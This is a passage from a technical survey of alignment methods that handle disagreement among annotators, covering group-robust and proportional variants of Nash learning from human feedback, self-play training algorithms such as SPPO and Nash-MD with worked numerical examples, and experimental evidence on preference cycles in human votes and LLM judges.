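If all members have the same favourite, and the KL constraint allows the policy to give it every time, the right side is zero, so the policy's shortfall is zero and the group's distortion is 1. Approximate agreement also helps. At β = 4.6, if the best fixed lottery falls short by 0.05 on average, the policy falls short by at most 0.12. The benefit depends on whether membership predicts preferences, because a group as divided as the whole population gets no better guarantee than the population does.

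### Coffees and explanations of the sky

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on the Great American Coffee Taste Test, a public dataset in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. They set aside 375 people to help choose the groups and used the other 3,369 for the experiment. The six groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people who rated their own coffee expertise from 1 to 4, parents, and people who mainly worked from home.

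The team rescaled the ratings to a 0–1 scale and used them as utilities. Each person in the training data supplied one simulated comparison, in which the coffee with the higher rating won and a coin toss settled ties. The team trained on 90% of the people and measured average utility on the rest, repeating this for 100 splits. The reference policy chose each coffee with equal probability, and the KL radius was 0.5.

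A second study used six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?". Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rated them while playing sixteen personas that differed in age, education, technical background and preferred style. The team combined these ratings into 1,664 artificial respondents and set aside 167 of them for choosing the groups, which left 1,497 for the experiment. The table gives the distortion of the worst-served group, averaged over all runs:

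| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone as the only group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Even choice among all options | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, NLHF's distortion for the population as a whole was only 1.005, so no problem was visible in the average. But NLHF had shifted towards coffees that older people, women and people with less expertise tended to like less, and the worst-served group would have done better with coffees served at random. A larger KL radius made NLHF better for the population and worse for these three groups. Random choice did badly in the second study partly because two of the six answers were false.

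Little of the difference comes from GLHF choosing its pairs adaptively, which NLHF did not do. With evenly drawn pairs, GLHF's figure for the coffees was still 1.09. When the comparisons followed the Bradley-Terry model with β = 4, GLHF's figure was 1.09 and NLHF's was 1.27.

The comparison also favours GLHF because NLHF had no access to the group memberships. Brodkey and colleagues explored the coffee data before choosing the groups, and picked several because their preferences differed from the population's. The results show that knowing group membership is useful when groups disagree, but not that GLHF is better than other methods that use it. Choosing among four coffees is also much simpler than choosing among a chatbot's possible answers, and the second study contains no human preferences. In practice, a minority that nobody has named in advance, or whose members the system cannot recognise,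 would get no protection.

### Letting the user choose

A model that has no information about its users can still serve a minority by offering several answers. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) studies a model that offers k answers and lets the user pick their favourite. The model wins against a single-answer rival if the user likes at least one of the k answers as much as the rival's.

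The best win rate that any method can guarantee with k answers is k/(k + 1), which is 1/2 for one answer, 2/3 for two and about 91% for ten. To see why no method can guarantee more, suppose people rank a huge number of responses at random. Whichever k answers the model offers, a rival can give a response that is almost never among them. A random person then prefers this response to all k answers with probability about 1/(k + 1).

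A single policy, sampled k times, can achieve this rate. The proof uses a game in which k + 1 players each submit one answer to a randomly drawn person. A player wins if that person strictly prefers the player's answer to all the others. The game has an equilibrium in which every player uses the same policy. At most one player can win, so by symmetry each wins with probability at most 1/(k + 1). No player can improve on this by switching, so a rival answer beats all k samples from this policy at most 1/(k + 1) of the time.

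Sampling the NLHF policy k times does not give the same guarantee. If 51% of people prefer A to B, all k samples are A, and a rival that answers B wins 49% of the time however large k is. In the game for k = 2, a player who gives the same answer as another player never wins. If the other two players each answer A with probability a, then answering A wins with probability 0.51 · (1 − a)² and answering B wins with probability 0.49 · a². These are equal at the equilibrium, a = 0.505. Two samples from this policy satisfy the user at least as well as the rival's answer 87.5% of the time, whether the rival answers A or B. They include the user's favourite 75% of the time.

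This weakness of NLHF is greatest when there is a Condorcet winner and no KL penalty. In the running example, which has a majority cycle, two samples from the maximal lottery win at least 74% of the time, already more than 2/3. A KL penalty also preserves some variety. With a 65 to 35 split between two answers, λ = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each answer equally often, NLHF gives the minority's answer 18% of the time, so ten samples would include it at least once 86% of the time.

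The multi-player policy gives up quality when the user sees only one answer. Cai and Zheng prove that a policy with the optimal guarantee for k answers wins at least ℓ/(k + 1) of the time when it gives ℓ ≤ k answers. A policy designed for four answers but used for one is therefore guaranteed to win only 20% of the time, compared with 50% for NLHF. If 80% of people prefer A to B, the equilibrium policy for k = 4 gives B 41% of the time. That mix works well in a list of four, but most people would be unhappy with B as their only answer.

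The guarantee also allows a policy to neglect small minorities. In the same example, always answering A achieves the required 4/5. A policy can have the optimal guarantee without ever offering a particular response, unless more than 1/(k + 1) of people rank that response first.

Cai and Zheng have not tested their method on language models. They also assume that the user, or an automatic selector, picks the best answer from the list. Few people will read ten long answers, and a selector that favoured the majority's choice would bring back the original problem.

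### Answers in proportion to their support

A model that gives everyone a single answer can choose it at random, with higher probabilities for responses that more people want. Random dictatorship makes this exactly proportional by setting each response's probability to the share of people who rank it first. As the section on the NLHF game explained, win rates do not always determine these shares, and changing the payoff can make a game match them only to a limited extent. Kim and colleagues do not use a game, and instead start by working out which shares are consistent with the win rates.

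Everyone who ranks a response first also prefers it to each alternative, so the share of people who rank it first cannot exceed its lowest win rate. In the running example, the lowest win rates are 40% for A, 35% for B and 25% for C. These add up to 100%, as the true shares must, so they are the true shares. In other cases some uncertainty remains. For example, if every win rate among three responses is 50%, each response could be the first choice of between none and half of the people. A policy that gives each response one third of the time then guarantees every response at least two thirds of its true share.

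Kim and colleagues formalise this kind of guarantee by requiring each response's probability to be at least α times its share of first choices, where α may depend on the population. A second condition limits how much people with the same favourite can gain by lying about their other preferences, so that they can make their favourite certain to win only if they are the whole population. RLHF and NLHF without a penalty violate both conditions, since a bare majority can get its favourite every time. The new method satisfies both. It also respects unanimous preferences and, unlike maximal lotteries, never lowers a response's probability when that response gains support.

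However, the method may not choose the Condorcet winner when one exists. For example, with a 51 to 49 split, a proportional policy gives the minority's answer 49% of the time. In the running example, which has no Condorcet winner, proportional shares win at least 47% of comparisons against any response, slightly less than the maximal lottery's 50%. The loss is greater when people agree on a second choice. In the earlier population with responses W, X, Y and Z, Z is everybody's second choice and the Condorcet winner, but exact proportionality never gives Z, even if everyone likes it almost as much as their favourite. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that gradually moves the policy from proportional shares towards the Condorcet winner, and developers have to decide how far to move it.

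### Several reward functions instead of one

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) keep reward modelling but fit an ensemble, which is a small set of weighted reward functions. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses x and y, the total weight of the reward functions that score x above y equals the share of annotators who prefer x to y. No single reward function can reproduce the win rates in the running example, but three can if they follow the rankings of the population's three groups and have weights of 40%, 35% and 25%.

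Developers train a separate policy for each reward function and don't need to know which annotator supplied which label. They can show users an answer from every policy, merge the answers into one, let users choose a policy, or draw a policy at random according to the weights. In the running example, drawing at random gives the proportional shares if each policy always gives its top-ranked response. Like other proportional methods, it may then fail to select a Condorcet winner.

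Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even for one prompt with exact win rates, so there is probably no fast general method. Approximate calibration requires far fewer reward functions than there are annotators. On the order of 1/ε reward functions are enough for a mean squared error of ε, although ε = 0.01 still means a typical error of ten percentage points. Halpern and colleagues add reward models one at a time and train each on the remaining error. Their ensembles matched annotators' preferences more closely than the best possible single reward function.

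A calibrated ensemble may not correspond to real groups of people. In the earlier example of two populations whose win rates are all 50%, either population's rankings form a perfect ensemble for both. Policies based on one population's rankings never give B, while policies based on the other's never give A, and the comparisons provide no reason to choose between them.

An ensemble may also include a reward function that almost everyone would reject. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove functions that disagree with annotators far more often than the best single function does, and that this increases calibration error by a limited amount. However, a function that reflects the unusual views of a small minority also disagrees with most annotators, so this step may remove the functions that represent the people the ensemble was supposed to include.

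Both the ensemble and the method of Kim and colleagues treat every conflicting label as a real difference between people. Suppose everyone prefers A to B but picks A only 80% of the time, roughly the reliability suggested by the small retest experiment described earlier. A proportional policy would then answer B 20% of the time, although nobody prefers it. RLHF has the opposite problem when it treats real disagreement as noise. Before adopting a proportional method, developers would need to ask some people the same question more than once, to estimate how much of the conflict would remain if everyone answered reliably.

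## Algorithms that train a model towards the equilibrium

The linear program that solved the running example is too large to solve for open-ended text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 200 tokens per response, there are about 10^940 possible responses. A developer could sample ten answers to a prompt, have the preference model judge all 45 pairs and solve the program for those ten. However, the resulting lottery would be unbeaten only among those ten answers, and the developer would have to repeat the process for every new prompt.

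Training algorithms instead use self-play. The model answers a prompt several times, a preference model compares the answers, and the algorithm shifts probability towards the winners. The obvious version makes each new policy the best reply to the last one, but in the running example it never converges. A policy that always answers B is replaced by one that always answers A, which beats B, then by one that always answers C, which beats A, and then by the first policy again.

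### Multiplicative weights by hand

Smaller steps help. The multiplicative weights method, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire applied to games in the 1990s, updates the policy by the rule

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y beats π_t)),

where η is a step size. Take η = 5, which is large enough to make the movement visible, and start from equal probabilities for A, B and C.

A wins 51.7% of comparisons against this first policy, B wins 53.3% and C wins 45%, counting identical responses as half a win. The rule multiplies their probabilities by e^(5 × 0.517) = 13.2, e^(5 × 0.533) = 14.4 and e^(5 × 0.45) = 9.5. After rescaling, the new policy chooses A with probability 0.36, B with 0.39 and C with 0.26.

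Against the new policy, A wins 53.3% of the time, B 51.0% and C 43.9%. The factors are now 14.3, 12.8 and 9.0, which give A a probability of 0.41, B 0.40 and C 0.19. A has overtaken B because A beats B and B has become more common.

| Updates so far | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 15 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.70 |
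| 20 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| **Average of the first 20 policies** | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| **Maximal lottery** | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Each update is a small Borda count that scores responses by their average win rate against the current policy's responses. In this example, the Borda winner depends on which response is most common, so the policy shifts towards A, then C, then B. After 20 updates, always answering A wins 61% of comparisons with the latest policy, but no response wins more than 51.5% against the average of the first 20 policies.

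### Why the average approaches the lottery

Let Z_t be the sum that rescales the probabilities in round t, and let π̄ be the average of the first T policies. Taking logarithms of the update rule and adding up all T rounds gives, for any response y,

log(π_{T+1}(y)/π_1(y)) = η · T · P(y beats π̄) − Σ log Z_t.

The left side is at most log(1/π_1(y)), because no probability exceeds 1. A policy wins exactly half of its comparisons with itself, and win rates lie between 0 and 1, so a standard inequality of Hoeffding bounds each log Z_t by η/2 + η²/8. Hence

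P(y beats π̄) ≤ 1/2 + log(1/π_1(y))/(ηT) + η/8.

With the best choice of η, the upper bound on response y's win rate exceeds one half by √(log(1/π_1(y))/(2T)). If the starting model gives three responses equal probability, about 5,500 rounds guarantee that none of them wins more than 51% of the time. If it gives a response probability e^(−200), guaranteeing that the response wins no more than 55% of the time takes 40,000 rounds. This is a worst-case bound, but it shows why a few rounds of training should not be expected to produce a policy that no possible response can beat by a significant margin.

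The latest policy has no such guarantee. In one update, its KL divergence from the maximal lottery p, KL(p ‖ π_t), changes by

log Z_t − η · P(p beats π_t).

In the running example, p ties with every response, so the last term is η/2. But log Z_t is greater than η/2 unless all three responses have the same win rate, because the exponential function curves upwards. Every update therefore moves the policy further from the lottery, and the divergence grows from 0.07 to 0.72 over the 20 updates. A smaller η slows this drift but doesn't reverse it.

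If there is a Condorcet winner p, it beats the current policy π_t with probability greater than one half, and with small enough steps the latest policy approaches p. Circling is a problem only where majority preferences form cycles among the best responses.

### One player is enough

Swamy and colleagues prove in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training one model is enough to approach the equilibrium of the two-player game. If both players start with the same policy and use the same update rule, the symmetry of the game keeps their policies identical in every round, so only one needs to be stored. This avoids training two models against each other, which takes a lot of compute and is often unstable.

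Their algorithm, self-play preference optimisation (SPO), works as follows:

1. Sample several responses from the current policy.
2. Ask the preference model to compare each response with the others.
3. Use the share of comparisons a response wins as its reward.
4. Adjust the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and repeat.

The reward for a given answer changes as the policy changes, whereas a reward model fitted once would keep it fixed.

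The convergence theorem holds for any "no-regret" update rule, such as multiplicative weights. The average payoff per round of a no-regret rule falls short of the best fixed strategy's by an amount that shrinks to zero. In the game without a penalty, if the total shortfall after T rounds is Reg(T), the average policy loses to any rival by an expected margin of at most 2 · Reg(T)/T. The main proof assumes exact win rates, and an appendix extends it to sampled comparisons. When one policy beats all others by more than Δ, and no other contest has a margin larger than Δ, the error shrinks like 1/T instead of 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors.

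The theorem concerns the average policy, but in practice Swamy and colleagues keep the single policy that scores best on validation data. They also reduce sampling by comparing each new attempt with a queue of 10 to 100 recent ones. This works for a single task, but a chatbot's answers to different prompts can't be compared, so a language model has to answer each prompt at least twice.

### SPPO: fitting the update by regression

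Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, developed a similar method independently and call it SPPO. It replaces reinforcement learning with a regression. In each round, the current policy π_t writes K responses to every prompt, and the preference model compares them with one another. The average of a response's K results is its estimated win rate P̂(y beats π_t). Training then minimises the average of

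[log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η · (P̂(y beats π_t) − 1/2)]²

over the sampled responses. The policy that results writes the responses for the next round. A response that wins half its comparisons keeps its probability, and one that wins more becomes more likely.

This is the multiplicative weights update, except that Wu and colleagues subtract η/2 instead of log Z_t, which depends on all possible responses. In the first round of the running example, the targets become 36.2%, 39.4% and 26.0%. These add up to 101.6%, so the fit can only approximate them. The discrepancy is small here but can grow with the step size.

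Sampling adds a larger error. With five random opponents, the estimated win rate of A in the first round has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, even if the preference model is perfect. The true gap between A and B is only 1.7 points. A language model can average out some of this noise across similar prompts, but a developer who draws few samples per prompt relies on this averaging.

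The convergence theorem avoids both problems by assuming that log Z_t and the win rates are known exactly. It also assumes that the model can represent every updated policy. Under these assumptions, with η proportional to 1/√T, the average policy's worst-case loss in the game without a penalty shrinks like 1/√T. SPPO keeps only the latest policy, so it does not compute this average.

Wu and colleagues argue that their SPPO loss has an advantage over DPO when there are few responses per prompt. DPO and IPO depend only on the gap between the winner's and the loser's log-ratios, log(π(y)/π_t(y)). If the target gap is 1 and training lowers the winner's log-ratio to −1 and the loser's to −2, the IPO loss is zero even though the better response has become less likely. The probability that both responses lose goes to other responses, which nobody has checked if only two were sampled. SPPO penalises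 this outcome because it has separate targets of 1/2 for the winner and −1/2 for the loser.

### Regression on pairs

Working with the difference between two responses also has an advantage, because log Z_t is the same for both and cancels. REBEL, a method by Gao and colleagues that Wu and colleagues compare with their own, fits the difference between the two responses' log-ratios to η times the difference between their win rates. With exact win rates and a flexible policy, the best fit is exactly the multiplicative weights update.

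It is even possible to skip the average win rates and use only the direct comparison between the two responses. The loss for a pair is then

[log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − log(π(z)/π_t(z)) − η · (P(y beats z) − 1/2)]²,

with y and z both drawn from π_t. In the first round of the running example, the target gaps are 0.75 for A over B, 1.25 for B over C and 0.50 for C over A. No policy can meet all three, because the gaps around a cycle must add up to zero. The least-squares compromise gives each response the average of its targets, counting zero against itself. That is 0.083 for A, 0.167 for B and −0.25 for C, which is exactly 5 times each response's win rate minus one half. The pairwise loss therefore reproduces the hand-worked update. A single yes-or-no label can also take the place of P(y beats z), since it has the right average.

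This is essentially IPO applied repeatedly to the policy's own fresh answers. According to Munos and colleagues, Calandriello and colleagues showed in 2024 that this online form of IPO finds the equilibrium. Cai and Zheng list iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO) and SPPO among the practical methods built on no-regret updates. Direct Nash Optimization uses a cross-entropy loss in theory, but according to Wu and colleagues its practical version uses repeated DPO instead.

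Repeated RLHF approximates the same update. When win rates are near one half, a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to comparisons of the current policy's answers is roughly 4 · (P(y beats π_t) − 1/2), plus a constant. Training on this reward with a KL penalty towards the current policy is then approximately a multiplicative weights step with η = 4/λ. Swamy and colleagues suggest for a similar reason that RLHF or DPO may approach the equilibrium on average if developers keep collecting fresh comparisons and update often enough. Reward-model methods therefore differ most from game-based methods when a developer fits the reward model once and never updates it.

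### Nash-MD: a mixed opponent

Munos and colleagues wanted an algorithm whose latest policy converges, because storing and sampling from many large models is expensive. Their algorithm, Nash-MD (the letters stand for mirror descent, a family that includes multiplicative weights), solves the game with a KL penalty of strength λ. In each round, the opponent is a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy:

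π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ηλ) · π_ref(y)^(ηλ)

The new policy is then

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_mix(y) · exp(η · P(y beats π_mix)).

The update starts from the mixture and also uses it as the opponent. The last policy in the table is A 0.20, B 0.75 and C 0.05. With a uniform reference policy, η = 5 and λ = 0.1, both exponents are one half, so the mixture is proportional to the square roots of the current probabilities, which gives A 0.29, B 0.56 and C 0.15. One update then produces A 0.40, B 0.52 and C 0.08. Plain multiplicative weights would give A 0.33, B 0.65 and C 0.02, pushing C further towards zero. The penalised equilibrium for this λ is A 0.44, B 0.32 and C 0.24.

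Let D_t be the divergence KL(π* ‖ π_t), where π* is the penalised equilibrium. Munos and colleagues prove that

D_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ηλ) · D_t + 2η².

The pull towards the reference policy shrinks the divergence in proportion to η, while the term 2η² accounts for the error from taking a finite step. With a constant step size, the bound does not fall below 2η/λ. If the step size decreases as η_t = 2/(λ(t + 2)), the latest policy satisfies D_T ≤ 8/(λ²(T + 1)).

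Because the bound has λ² in its denominator, bringing it down to 0.01 takes about 80,000 rounds for λ = 0.1 and 8 million for λ = 0.01. The proof assumes exact win rates and a separate, freely adjustable probability for every response.

Ordinary mirror descent on the penalised game pulls the policy towards the reference policy in the same way, but the opponent is π_t itself. Munos and colleagues cite a result by Shani and colleagues that the latest policy also converges, at a speed that depends on the inverse of the reference policy's smallest non-zero probability. This inverse is extremely large for long texts, and the bound for Nash-MD does not contain it.

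A real model cannot rescale the geometric mixture over all possible texts. An approximation mixes the two models' probabilities one token at a time. For training, Munos and colleagues sample y from the policy and y′ from the mixture, have the preference model compare them, and change the policy's parameters in the direction

∇ log π(y) · [P(y beats y′) − 1/2 − λ · log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

The answer becomes more likely if it wins by enough to justify its distance from the reference policy. Developers can set the weight of the reference policy in the mixture anywhere from zero, which is pure self-play, to one, which means always playing against the reference policy. A variant called Nash-EMA uses an opponent whose parameters are a moving average of past parameters. The convergence theorem covers neither of these versions.

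### Reaching the original equilibrium with the latest policy

Nash-MD's latest policy converges to the penalised equilibrium, which may be far from a maximal lottery. Several older techniques from game theory converge to the unpenalised equilibrium without averaging.

**Looking ahead.** The extragradient method makes a tentative update, measures win rates against the resulting policy, and uses them to update the original policy. In the running example with η = 5, the tentative policy is A 0.36, B 0.39 and C 0.26, as computed above. The real update uses win rates against that policy to move from equal probabilities to A 0.40, B 0.36 and C 0.25. The divergence from the lottery falls from 0.069 to 0.058, whereas the plain update raised it to 0.085. The real update takes into account that A will gain on B, which cancels much of the circling.

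Optimistic methods avoid the extra measurement by extrapolating from the previous round. They replace P(y beats π_t) in the exponent with 2 · P(y beats π_t) − P(y beats π_{t−1}). *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics* (2026) cites a 2020 proof that this kind of error can shrink by a constant factor per round in finite games if each player sees the exact payoff of every option.

**Moving the reference policy.** COMAL, which Cai and Zheng adapt to games of their own, is based on the proximal method from optimisation. It solves the penalised game with the latest policy as the reference, makes the solution the new reference, and repeats. The next policy then satisfies

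π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(P(y beats π_{t+1})/λ).

This is multiplicative weights with η = 1/λ, except that the opponent is the new policy instead of the old one. That change reverses the earlier result. For a maximal lottery p, the same calculation now gives

KL(p ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(p ‖ π_t) − KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t),

so the policy gets closer to the lottery whenever it moves. In the running example with λ = 0.1, the first round ends at A 0.44, B 0.32 and C 0.24. By the fourth, the policy is A 0.56, B 0.17 and C 0.27, and the divergence has fallen from 0.069 to 0.008. The policy still circles, but inwards.

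Each of these rounds requires solving a whole game, so a developer needs an inner loop of Nash-MD, SPPO or a similar method. The theorem assumes exact solutions and a starting policy that uses the same responses as the equilibrium. It guarantees convergence in the limit but gives no rate, as Cai and Zheng acknowledge.

**Learning from samples.** Exact win rates are never available in practice, and sampling makes it harder for the latest policy to converge. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) compares the best possible errors after t rounds when players see only their own sampled payoffs. The error is of order t^(−1/2) for the average policy. For the latest policy, it is of order t^(−1/3) in expectation and t^(−1/4) if the guarantee must hold with high probability. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes 100, 1,000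 or 10,000 times as many rounds, respectively.

The paper's own algorithm restores the rate of t^(−1/2) for the latest policy by also using the opponent's choice. This information is already available in preference learning, because whoever records a comparison knows both responses. An earlier 2026 algorithm had an error of order d²/√t, where d is the number of possible responses. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) claims the first high-probability guarantee with the best possible dependence on both d and t, up to logarithmic factors.

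These results would suit a fixed list of candidate answers. With d = 100, and ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of d²/√t falls to 0.1 only after ten billion comparisons, so the dependence on d matters. For open-ended text, d is so large that bounds of this type are of little use unless they exploit similarities between answers.

### More than two players

A 2025 proposal by a different Wu and colleagues has several players, and each player's payoff is its average win rate against the others. Cai and Zheng point out that the NLHF policy is already an equilibrium of this game, so in theory the extra players add nothing. The proposal reportedly trained better models when the opponents differed from one another, but then the players are no longer interchangeable and the algorithm no longer solves the original game.

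The game that Cai and Zheng designed for models offering k answers has a different equilibrium and is harder to solve. When k is two or more, nobody has proved in general that no-regret self-play converges to this equilibrium. Cai and Zheng prove that if a gradient method converges, it converges to an equilibrium, but it might not converge. They also prove a guarantee for stored policies, which requires the developer to draw one of the T past policies and take all k answers from it.

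The contest is easier to solve if the rival also samples its ℓ answers independently from a single policy. It then becomes a two-player game that is concave for one player and convex for the other. The game is not symmetric, because the players have different numbers of answers. But if exact ties are broken at random, their gradients are still mirror images whenever both use the same policy. A single policy can therefore play both sides, and COMAL's latest policy converges. Cai and Zheng have not tried this on language models.

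### What the methods cost

The table compares the work for one prompt in one round of training. The self-play row covers SPO, SPPO and the pairwise regressions when they compare all K answers.

| Method | New answers | Calls to the judge | Main models needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on existing data | 0 | 0 | policy, reference |
| RLHF | 1 | 1 | policy, reference, reward model |
| Nash-MD with sampled answers | 2 | 1 | policy, reference, preference model |
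| Self-play with K answers | K | K(K − 1)/2 | policy, previous policy, preference model |

For K = 5, self-play needs 10 judgements, or 20 if the developer runs the preference model in both orders. A reward model would score the same five answers in five calls. Judging the answers may still take less compute than generating them. Wu and colleagues used PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, to train policies with 7 and 8 billion, and a judge processes an answer in one pass while the policy generates it token by token. Nash-MD's second answer takes more compute to generate than the first, because the mixture needs the probabilities of both the policy and the reference policy for each token.

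SPPO saves compute by generating all its answers at the start of a round and training on them for a while. It also does not need the value model that PPO usually trains. Extragradient methods roughly double the sampling, and COMAL multiplies it by the number of inner updates.

Averaging takes a lot of memory. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 100 stored policies need 1.4 terabytes. A developer would also have to serve all of them to users. Merging them into one model by averaging their parameters would reduce both requirements but, as noted earlier, does not average their behaviour.

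### Errors in the preference model

All these algorithms solve the game that the preference model defines. If the model's win rates are off by at most ε, the exact equilibrium still wins at least 1/2 − ε of real comparisons against any rival, as shown earlier. But an error in favour of a response does not necessarily make that response more common. If the model overestimates C's win rate over A in the running example as 65% instead of 60%, the lottery changes from A 0.50, B 0.20 and C 0.30 to about A 0.45, B 0.27 and C 0.27. C's share falls even though the error favours C, and only B's share rises. A developer who tries to trace the error from the answers that have become too common may therefore check the wrong win rates.

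The more serious danger is an answer unlike anything in the preference model's training data. If the model wrongly predicts that some nonsensical text beats every other answer by 51 to 49, that text is the Condorcet winner of the estimated game, and the unpenalised equilibrium gives it all the probability. *RSPO* (2025) raises this concern about SPPO. After several rounds, the policy can move far from the reference policy, and a small judge such as PairRM may then be badly wrong about its answers. The paper therefore adds a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

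A KL penalty strongly protects against nonsense that the reference policy rarely produces. Win rates differ by at most 1, so the penalised equilibrium can raise an answer's probability by a factor of at most e^(1/λ) over the reference policy. With λ = 0.1, a text with reference probability e^(−200) stays below e^(−190), whatever win rate the preference model assigns it. The same limit applies to excellent answers that the reference policy almost never gives, and the algorithm cannot distinguish them from nonsense.

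Stopping early also keeps the policy close to the starting model. One multiplicative weights update changes the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e^η, so T updates change them by at most e^(ηT), the same bound that a penalty with λ = 1/(ηT) gives. Methods that keep moving the reference policy gradually lose this protection, because they reach the original equilibrium by no longer tying the policy to the starting model.

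Some errors affect the size of a win but not its direction. *S-SPPO* (2026) argues that the margins SPPO learns from are poorly calibrated, and rescales them by how similar in meaning the winning and losing answers are. In the exact game, rescaling margins unevenly changes the lottery whenever there is a cycle, so such a correction helps only if the new margins are closer to people's real win rates.

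## What experiments have measured

The practical effect of using NLHF depends on how often majority preferences form cycles and how often reward models miss a Condorcet winner. The evidence comes from human votes, language models acting as judges, and a few training runs.

### Cycles in human votes

The largest public collections of human votes compare whole models. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined win rates for a selection of Chatbot Arena models. GPT-4 beat every other model in the selection head to head, so it was the Condorcet winner.

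The table still did not fit a Bradley-Terry model. Under such a model, if i beats j and j beats k, then i must beat k by at least the larger of the two margins. The Arena votes broke this rule for three weak language models (RWKV-4-Raven-14B, Alpaca 13B and Dolly v2 12B). The votes for another three broke a looser rule that requires only the smaller margin. A table can break both rules without containing a cycle, and with few votes it can break them by chance.

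Small samples can also create cycles. For *Game Arena* (2026), eight language models played 31,472 games of Werewolf, a party game with hidden roles. The full results contain no cycle, but random samples of 1,000 of these games averaged about two cycles each, compared with 0.047 for samples as large as the original. The same statistical problem arises with human preferences. If three options are equally good and a coin toss decides each pairwise comparison, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a cycle appears 25% of the time.

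Votes on whole models are also weak evidence about single prompts, where the choice between RLHF and NLHF matters. Arena users write their own prompts, so few prompts attract enough votes to fill a table like the one for A, B and C. Pooling prompts can hide cycles or create them where nobody disagrees. Suppose everyone ranks three models 1, 2, 3 for coding, 2, 3, 1 for fiction and 3, 1, 2 for history. Every prompt then has a unanimous winner, but if each topic supplies a third of the prompts, the pooled votes have Model 1 beating Model 2, Model 2 beating Model 3 and Model 3 beating Model 1, each by two to one.

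Preference cycles occur in real populations. Liu and colleagues cite an example from a 2001 paper by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard. But the Arena data cannot show how often cycles occur among people judging answers to the same prompt.

### Cycles in the judgements of language models

Language models are much cheaper to question than people, so researchers have measured their consistency in more detail. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares other models' answers. For several groups of three models, they counted the prompts on which the judge's preferences were intransitive. They showed the judge each pair of answers twice in each order and averaged the results.

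| The three models | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Far apart in quality | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Best one far ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Best two close, third far behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's preferences formed cycles almost as often as the 25% expected from coin tosses. On more than 96% of prompts, swapping the order of the answers reversed at least one of its preferences. GPT-4 Turbo was less sensitive to order, but it produced some cycles even on prompts where the order made no difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that it may apply different criteria to different pairs when answers are similar in quality. Asking the judge to reason step by step made it less sensitive to order but produced more cycles.

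Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models when they averaged over all prompts, but the results still did not fully fit the Bradley-Terry model. GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. A Bradley-Terry model would predict the same 68% win rate for GPT-4 Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

Both judges date from 2023. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) reviews later studies and concludes that intransitivity is common, varies between tasks and is worse for weaker judges. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports an overall intransitivity rate of 10.8% for Llama 3 8B. Stronger judges may therefore produce fewer cycles, though Pokharel and colleagues warn that consistency within one run does not guarantee the same ranking in the next.

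Researchers disagree about what causes these cycles. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) reports that removing them from the data improved response selection, model rankings and instruction tuning, and concludes that most of them are noise. The improvements are suggestive but not conclusive, because methods that assume a consistent ranking could benefit from consistent data even if the cycles were real. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains cycles as a mixture of several consistent rankings within one model, much as three groups of people produce the cycle in the running example.

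This matters for NLHF because developers often train on a model's judgements. If the judge's mistakes create cycles, the equilibrium randomises among answers even when people agree on the best one.

Some datasets of cyclic preferences can't be used to estimate how common cycles are, because researchers built them to contain cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) searched existing ratings for cases where, for example, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness and C beats A on honesty. This produced four test sets of 216 to 363 cases, which can be used to test whether a preference model can represent a cycle.

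### A population with known preferences

An experiment in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* used imaginary people, so their preferences did not have to be measured. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model without instruction tuning, to name its favourite colour. For each imaginary population, they generated 2,048 comparisons, each by sampling two colours and one person to choose between them. They trained one copy of Gemma with RLHF and another with SPO, the self-play algorithm of Swamy and colleagues.

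| Population | RLHF answers | SPO answers |
|---|---|---|
| 40% rank red, green, blue; 60% rank blue, red, green | red, almost always | blue, almost always |
| The same people, choosing only between red and blue | blue, almost always | blue, almost always |
| Three equal groups whose majorities form a cycle | green, always | each colour about a third of the time |

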